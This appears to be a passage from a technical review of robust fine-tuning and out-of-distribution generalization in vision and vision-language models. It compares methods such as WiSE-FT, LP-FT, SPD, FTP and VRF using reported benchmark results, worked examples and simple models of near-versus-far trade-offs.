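Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined the effect of pretraining image by image. They used five datasets, each with images in several styles or from several places. In each test, they fine-tuned a CLIP model on all but one of a dataset's styles or places and tested it on the one left out.

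They compared two ways to predict whether the fine-tuned model would be right about a test image. The image's similarity to its closest match in the 400 million pretraining images predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the pretrained model's vector for the image and its vector for a caption with the correct label. It predicted accuracy much better, even though they measured it before fine-tuning.

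A model can do badly on a kind of image that was present in its pretraining data, because it may not have learned to connect such images with the right words. Poor accuracy alone therefore does not establish "missing coverage."

Teterwak and colleagues then split the test images at an alignment of 0.21. They left out images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the label often appeared as text in the picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. CLIPood is a robust method that averages the model's weights with the pretrained weights during training.

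| Method | Well aligned, all five | Poorly aligned, all five | Poorly aligned, TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 | 4.5 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 19.9 |
| Training on all groups | 91.0 | 75.8 | 83.2 |

Vanilla fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on well-aligned images and by 1.1 points on poorly aligned ones. This fits the idea that accuracy can fall further when it starts higher. But the small average loss on poorly aligned images combines a 12-point gain on TerraIncognita with losses on each of the other four datasets. On DomainNet, for example, accuracy on poorly aligned images fell from 26.3 to 22.3 per cent, even though it started low.

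On TerraIncognita, a model that also trained on photographs from the test location reached 83.2 per cent accuracy, so the animals are recognizable. When models trained only on other locations, no method exceeded 24.9 per cent. These models lacked relevant data, which staying close to the pretrained weights could not provide.

The split does not generally identify why an image has a low score. Zero-shot CLIP already misclassifies most images with low alignment. Teterwak and colleagues also found that alignment tends to be lower when the labelled object is small. A photograph of a street with a distant car may have low alignment because it shows many other things, even if cars and streets were common in the pretraining data.

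### Stating gains fairly

The same result can look large or small depending on the comparison. Three measures are useful, where a is a method's accuracy, z the zero-shot accuracy and v the accuracy after vanilla fine-tuning:

- points over zero-shot: a − z
- points over vanilla fine-tuning: a − v
- share of the zero-shot error removed: (a − z) / (100 − z).

On TextVQA, where z is 14.86 and v is 42.08, they give the following results:

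| Method | Accuracy (%) | Points over zero-shot | Points over vanilla | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 36.98 | +22.1 | −5.1 | 26% |
| Vanilla | 42.08 | +27.2 | 0 | 32% |
| SPD | 43.56 | +28.7 | +1.5 | 34% |
| FTP | 49.12 | +34.3 | +7.0 | 40% |

WiSE-FT is more accurate than the zero-shot model but less accurate than vanilla fine-tuning. Its gain over zero-shot reflects the whole benefit of fine-tuning, including any gain from learning the answer format, so the comparison with vanilla fine-tuning is the one that isolates what the robust method adds.

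Gains on tests with different baselines are easier to compare as shares of the error removed. CLIP gained only 3.4 points on CIFAR-10.1, but that removed 45 per cent of its errors. PaliGemma gained 27.2 points on TextVQA, which removed 32 per cent of its errors. This measure assumes that 100 per cent accuracy is attainable, which is unrealistic for TextVQA at low resolution. If the limit is instead the 55.5 per cent that Beyer and colleagues reached by training on TextVQA, FTP closed about half of the gap between vanilla fine-tuning and that limit.

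Improvements expressed as a percentage of a baseline score are easy to misread. Huang, Tian and colleagues list DiGraP's OOD improvement on the DomainNet questions as 2.63 per cent of the vanilla fine-tuning score, which is a difference of 1.57 points in accuracy. Such percentages are almost meaningless when the baseline is very low. LLaVA's VQAv2 score rose by more than 2,000 per cent, mostly because it had started near zero.

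The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Teterwak and colleagues argue that current methods mainly exploit what the model learned in pretraining. CLIPood gained more over zero-shot on poorly aligned images (9.0 points) than on well-aligned ones (5.7), which seems to contradict them. But it removed a smaller share of the zero-shot error on the poorly aligned images, 17 per cent compared with 27.

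## Why gains on near and far test sets can conflict

The usual explanation for the near-far trade-off is that a model has to give up some of what it learned in pretraining in order to fit new data. The argument has four premises:

1. The pretrained weights contain the ability that far tests require.
2. Fine-tuning overwrites part of that ability.
3. A stronger constraint on the weights preserves more of it.
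4. The constraint makes the model fit the training data less well, and near tests reward that fit.

If all four are true, tightening the constraint should raise far accuracy and lower near accuracy. The first two have good support for some image models. The third is the weakest, since several methods that stay close to the pretrained model do badly on far tests.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

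*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-developed theory of the damage. The theory covers a network with two linear layers. The first turns an input into features, and the second, called the head, turns the features into an answer. The result requires good pretrained features, a head that starts at random or at zero, and test inputs that vary in directions the training inputs do not cover.

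Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, so the model only has to learn to multiply it by 2. In every training example, x₂ is zero.

Linear probing changes only the head. It learns the value 2, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning, starting from a head of zero, changes the head and the feature's weight on x₁ together, and it stops when their product is 2. With very small training steps, this happens at a head of 1.25 and a weight of 1.60. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, because no training example uses it. The fine-tuned model therefore computes

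1.25 × (1.60x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

It makes no errors on the training data, but its answer to the input (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2.

Fine-tuning left intact the feature's weight on x₂, which the far input needs, but the head adapted to a larger weight on x₁ and no longer suits the weight on x₂. A model with a single linear layer can't be damaged this way, because it has no shared head through which the change could affect new directions.

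Stopping early would not help in this example, since the head rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general result, a lower bound on the OOD error that holds throughout training. The bound is higher when the starting head is further from the ideal one, and lower when the pretrained features have more error. If the features are poor enough, the bound is too low to be informative. LP-FT avoids the problem by starting from the head that linear probing found, which is already 2 in this example.

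Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten shifted datasets. They used two of these, CIFAR-10.1 and STL-10, to test models trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 is a close re-creation of CIFAR-10, while STL-10 has photographs of the same kinds of object from another source. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 |
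| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| STL-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Average of all ten shifted sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning beat linear probing by almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1 but lost to it on STL-10. Its only other win among the ten test sets was on ImageNet-V2. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 both closely re-create the training data, and the theory predicts that fine-tuning will win when the shift is small. But LP-FT did best on both CIFAR-10.1 and STL-10, so even here, improving near accuracy did not require giving up far accuracy.

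The advantage of linear probing also depended on good pretrained features. On Living-17, which tests animal classes with unfamiliar subtypes, linear probing reached 82.2 per cent accuracy and fine-tuning 77.8 per cent. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning did better, by 71 per cent to 66.

Direct measurements of the features fit the theory only loosely. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution (ID) images just 13 per cent further than those of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. In the theory's linear model, features do not move at all in directions that the fine-tuning data does not cover.

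The theory gives little reason to expect the same damage in PaliGemma, which keeps its pretrained output layer rather than starting with a randomly initialized head. LP-FT, the remedy that follows from the theory, did worse than vanilla fine-tuning on the far VQA sets.

### Changes to MedSAM's decoder

Haralovic and colleagues looked for the damage inside MedSAM. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same images. If X and Y hold the two models' features, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted, then

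CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale.

They then correlated this similarity with the gain in Dice score over the zero-shot model. The table gives rank correlations.

| Part of the model | ID | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | −0.282 | −0.281 | 0.091 |
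| Decoder layers | −0.075 | −0.022 | 0.726 |
| Output layer | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.755 |

On far images, models that kept the original decoder's arrangement did better, while similarity in the encoder hardly mattered. Haralovic and colleagues caution that their 3,000 observations are not independent, because they share images and models, so the significance tests are only descriptive.

The far correlations are also partly circular. Every method did worse than the zero-shot model on far images, so a model whose output resembles the zero-shot model's will tend to score better there, whatever caused the other models' outputs to change. The correlation for the output layer is therefore close to a correlation of accuracy with itself.

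Training only the decoder reduced accuracy on far images about as little as training LoRA matrices only in the encoder, so changes to the decoder do not seem to be the whole problem. The large losses came from standard LoRA and the two kinds of visual prompt tuning, all of which train the decoder while also changing the features it receives. This resembles the damage in the linear example, where the head and the features adapt to each other. Full fine-tuning also changes both parts and lost the least accuracy, but it used a lower learning rate. Haralovic and colleagues did not test whether this mutual adaptation caused the losses, and the theorem does not directly cover MedSAM because its decoder does not start from random weights.

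### Why staying close is not enough

WiSE-FT and linear probing both limit how much the model changes, yet both did worse than vanilla fine-tuning on the far VQA sets. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that a stronger constraint preserves more. In MedSAM, full fine-tuning also beat the more restricted LoRA on far images, but the two used different learning rates, so the comparison is weak evidence.

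Linear probing may be a weaker counterexample than it seems. If only the last layer changes, attention should stay exactly the same, but Huang and colleagues measured different attention in the pretrained and linearly probed models. One possible reason is that PaliGemma's language model uses the same vectors to represent input words and to produce output words, so training the last layer could also change how the model represents every question.

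The size of the weight change is also a poor guide to forgetting in language models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes consistently tracked the loss of earlier skills. A better predictor was how much the model's answers to the new task had changed, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

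KL = average over inputs x of Σ (over answers y) π₀(y | x) · log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)].

Here π₀ is the probability that the original model gives an answer, and π is the probability after fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested this on a small network that had learned to classify digits as odd or even and to recognize clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could reach perfect accuracy with many different sets of answers. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. When they trained it on the correct answers closest to its original ones, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning.

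In their language models, the same kind of curve explained 71 per cent of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. Both papers measured performance on unrelated tasks, so neither shows that KL predicts accuracy on far versions of the same task.

The output penalty in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* applies only to altered copies of the training images, which are near data, so it gives no guarantee about inputs from other sources.

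### Where the change falls

One reply is that where fine-tuning changes a model matters more than how much it changes it. The strongest support in robust fine-tuning is a comparison on DomainNet, in which SPD and L2-SP moved CLIP equally far from its pretrained weights but differed by four points in out-of-distribution accuracy.

A card game provides similar evidence. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained language models to combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. A Llama model's accuracy on the changed rule peaked at 17.5 per cent and fell to 9.0 per cent by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

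Jin, Lv and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions (singular vectors) and the strength of each direction (singular values). Fine-tuning rotated the directions but hardly changed the strengths. When they restored the original directions for the strongest 20 per cent, or for the first quarter of the layers, the models recovered 70 to 80 per cent of their OOD performance. This is better evidence than a correlation, because restoring a small part of the model reversed most of the loss.

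The best layers to train also depend on the task. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained only some layers of a model on a small amount of shifted data. This matched or beat common fine-tuning methods, and for corrupted images, training only the first few layers worked best. However, their models learned from labelled examples of the shift, which are not available in a far test.

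These results support a weaker version of the third premise, in which a constraint helps if it protects the right parts of the model. This version is more plausible but less useful, because researchers can't use it to predict which method will do best on far data unless they can identify those parts beforehand.

### A hidden ability in PaliGemma

FTP's largest far gain came on TextVQA, where PaliGemma's zero-shot accuracy was very low. This seems to contradict the first premise, because there was little measured ability to preserve. But PaliGemma may have scored low partly because of the form of its answers, despite the reading skill it gained in pretraining. If so, FTP may have preserved more of that skill than vanilla fine-tuning did.

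Nobody has tested this explanation, but a researcher could do so by asking the fine-tuned models to transcribe the text in TextVQA images. If the explanation is right, the FTP model should transcribe more accurately than the vanilla one. The LLaVA result counts somewhat against the explanation, because LLaVA's low zero-shot score also came largely from the form of its answers, yet FTP did worse than vanilla fine-tuning on its far test sets.

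### A model with two optima

The fourth premise is only partly true. Near accuracy followed ID accuracy almost exactly on the VQA benchmark, but a constraint does not always reduce ID accuracy. For example, SPD had a higher ID score than vanilla fine-tuning. Perhaps a constraint reduces accuracy only when it is tight enough.

A simple model can represent this. Let t be the distance from the pretrained weights, on a scale where vanilla fine-tuning ends at 1. Suppose that

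near error = (t − 0.9)² and far error = (t − 0.4)².

Near error is lowest at a distance of 0.9 and far error at 0.4. Between these two points, increasing the distance lowers the near error but raises the far error, and reducing it does the reverse. Outside this range, moving the model closer to it lowers both errors. If far questions have weight w and near questions 1 − w, the best distance is 0.9 − 0.5w.

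The positions of SPD and FTP in the table are chosen to match their results. WiSE-FT has to be at 0.5 because it averages the two sets of weights equally.

| Method | t | Near error | Far error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| FTP | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| SPD | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The model reproduces the main VQA result for three methods. SPD beats vanilla fine-tuning on both near and far data, because vanilla fine-tuning has gone past the optimum for each. FTP is the best of the three on far data and the worst on near data.

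It fails for the other two, the zero-shot model and WiSE-FT. According to the table, both should beat vanilla fine-tuning on far data, but both did worse. Moving the far optimum to 0.8 and FTP to 0.75 puts all five in the right order on both groups. This is weak support, since it means choosing four numbers after seeing the results. This adjustment also suggests that the best distance for far VQA data is not much shorter than the best distance for near data.

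No such adjustment can account for LP-FT's results. LP-FT scored about one point higher than FTP on the near sets but almost 11 points lower on the far sets. In the model, two methods with similar near errors and very different far errors must lie on opposite sides of the near optimum, so LP-FT would have to have moved past it. On Living-17, however, Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT changed the features nearly 20 times less than vanilla fine-tuning. Even if LP-FT did move too far in PaliGemma, the adjusted numbers can't place it below WiSE-FT on far data and above FTP on near data, so a single distance is not enough to describe these methods.

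The model still helps explain why the trade-off appears in some experiments but not others. When Huang and colleagues trained all of PaliGemma's weights, SPD and FTP beat vanilla fine-tuning on the near and far test sets, which would happen if vanilla fine-tuning had overshot both optima. With LLaVA, FTP may have stopped short of both. These explanations are guesses until someone measures the distances.

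### Evidence for separate optima

Experiments that average two models show separate optima more directly, because they vary only the weight given to each model. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, combined a zero-shot CLIP model with one fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy was highest when the fine-tuned model had a weight of 0.5, and average accuracy on five shifted sets was highest at 0.3. Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points and raised average accuracy on the shifted sets by 1.6 points.

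Their comparison is between ID and OOD data, but WiSE-FT with a larger CLIP model showed the same difference between near and far test sets. The best mixing weight was higher for ImageNet-V2 (near) than for ImageNet-R (far).

Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by giving each image its own weight. Their method, VRF, works as follows:

1. Collect the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model gets wrong.
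2. For a new image, measure the distance d from its features to those of the k-th closest image in this collection.
3. Give the fine-tuned model's prediction the weight 1 / (1 + e^((d − a)/b)) and the zero-shot model's prediction the rest.

One of the paper's illustrations uses a = 1.5 and b = 0.6. With these settings, the fine-tuned model gets a weight of 0.73 for an image at a distance of 0.9 and 0.38 for one at 1.8. The method therefore relies more on the fine-tuned model where the zero-shot model is known to fail. The next table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP ViT-B/16.

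| Method | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights (WiSE-FT) | 82.5 | 73.1 | 75.1 | 60.6 |
| Averaging predictions | 82.2 | 72.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 61.8 |

On every measure, VRF did at least as well as averaging predictions with one fixed weight, so part of the conflict comes from using the same weight for all inputs. Compared with WiSE-FT, however, VRF gained 3.6 points on the far set, ImageNet-R, and lost 1.0 on the near set, ImageNet-V2, so a trade-off remained. The pattern was the same with the smaller ViT-B/32.

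Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed image models during training. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy expected from its in-distribution accuracy. They estimated the expected accuracy from a large set of ordinary models. Their formula gives 68.8 per cent on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 80 per cent on ImageNet, so if that model scored 72 per cent on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness would be 3.2 points.

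In pretrained models, effective robustness (OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts) rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. OOD accuracy kept rising during the decline, but more slowly than ID accuracy would predict, so stopping at the peak would have given lower ID and OOD accuracy than finishing fine-tuning. The result gives only limited support to the two-optima model, in which far accuracy itself has to fall.

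Andreassen and colleagues also tested whether a model stays more robust if it keeps its accuracy on the pretraining data. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a small network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69 to 39 per cent. Mixing ImageNet images into the training held that accuracy at 63 per cent, but the network kept no more of its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, a near test. The experiment did not include a far test.

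A language model's OOD accuracy can fall while its ID accuracy improves. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) found this in the card game and two other controlled tasks, then looked for it in a wider set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on reasoning problems and compared the version with the best OOD score to the final one. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 59.7 to 62.5 per cent between the two versions, while the average on six other tests fell from 55.3 to 51.1 per cent.

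Two of the six OOD tests account for most of this fall. Accuracy dropped by 9.2 points on a test of following instructions and by 7.5 points on a test of truthful answers, but by less than 1.5 points on each of the three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Jin, Luan and colleagues picked the best version by its OOD score, which somewhat exaggerates the later decline.

The card game only partly fits the near-far account. Its OOD version keeps the same cards and goal but changes one rule, so most definitions would class it as a near test. Yet accuracy on it peaked early, as the two-optima model predicts for far tests. Continued training probably strengthened the fine-tuned model's tendency to count a king as 10, which is wrong under the new rule. The kind of change may therefore matter more than its size.

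### Kinds of shift as an alternative

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate two kinds of shift. Diversity shift means that the test data has features absent from the training data, or the reverse. Correlation shift means that a feature occurs in both but goes with different labels. Both definitions concern only features z that do not determine the correct label y. With p for probabilities in training and q for those in testing, Ye and colleagues define

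diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ (over y) |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features found in both.

Suppose there are two classes, and half the images in both the training and test sets are red and half are green. In training, 90 per cent of red images and 10 per cent of green ones belong to the first class. In testing, the percentages are reversed. Diversity shift is zero, because no colour is new, but correlation shift is 0.8. If instead 40 per cent of the test images were blue, a colour absent from training, the blue images would contribute 0.2 to diversity shift.

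Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialized training algorithms with ordinary training. Three did better overall on four datasets with mainly diversity shift, and two others did better on three datasets with mainly correlation shift, but none did better on both. The result for correlation shift depends on a toy dataset of coloured digits, since neither of the two algorithms clearly beat ordinary training on the more realistic datasets. Unlike robust fine-tuning methods, most of the 15 algorithms learn from several training sources at once. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of interpretable models, still uses the distinction between diversity and correlation shift.

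This account could explain much of the VQA result without reference to distance. The far sets contain new kinds of question, which is mainly diversity shift, and FTP led on all three. FTP trailed SPD most on VQA-CE, where shortcuts learned from the training data lead to wrong answers, as under correlation shift. But the FRAMES-VQA sets meant to test changed correlations are all near, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of distance from that of the kind of shift. A far test with strong correlation shift would help separate the two.

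Common distance measures are also unlikely to reveal the difference. When Ye and colleagues varied the link between colour and label in the coloured digits, their estimate of correlation shift rose from 0 to 0.67, but maximum mean discrepancy, one of the two measures Huang and colleagues used, rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. Adding a new colour raised the discrepancy to 1.00. ImageNet-V2 also has some correlation shift, even though its images look almost the same as ImageNet's.

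### Attention to the question and the image

Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on how PaliGemma divides its attention between the image and the question. The model splits both into small pieces called tokens. For each token, they divided its total attention to the question by its total attention to the image, then averaged this ratio separately for image tokens and question tokens. A high average for question tokens means they attend mostly to the question, and a low average for image tokens means they attend mostly to the image.

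| Model | Ratio for image tokens | Ratio for question tokens | Near accuracy (%) | Far accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.89 | 2.37 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 0.75 | 1.89 | 75.1 | 37.8 |
| Linear probing | 0.71 | 2.10 | 67.4 | 30.2 |
| LP-FT | 0.94 | 2.39 | 73.4 | 31.2 |
| FTP | 0.92 | 2.72 | 72.3 | 42.0 |
| SPD | 0.61 | 1.93 | 75.9 | 38.9 |

FTP has the highest ratio for question tokens, and SPD has the lowest for image tokens. Huang and colleagues propose that a robust model might combine the two, with image and question tokens each attending mainly to tokens of their own type.

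LP-FT has the second-highest ratio for question tokens of the fine-tuned models, but the second-lowest far accuracy. Across the five fine-tuned models, the correlation between this ratio and far accuracy is 0.20, but it falls to −0.79 when FTP is excluded. The ratio for image tokens has almost no correlation with near accuracy (−0.10).

LP-FT also matches the pretrained model's attention almost exactly, which is further evidence that resembling the pretrained model does not ensure good far accuracy.

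The hypothesis also conflicts with another of Huang and colleagues' interpretations. They found that question tokens attend more to the image when an example is far from the training data, and they suggest that on familiar examples the model relies on shortcuts within the question. If so, a high ratio for question tokens could indicate shortcuts rather than robustness. Their comparison is uneven, however, because the overall averages are nearly identical to those for familiar examples, which implies that only a few per cent of examples counted as distant.

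Question length could affect the ratio too, because a longer question has more tokens to receive attention. The attention pattern could also just as easily be a side effect of each method as the cause of its accuracy. An experiment that changed the pattern during fine-tuning would test this better than comparing five finished models.
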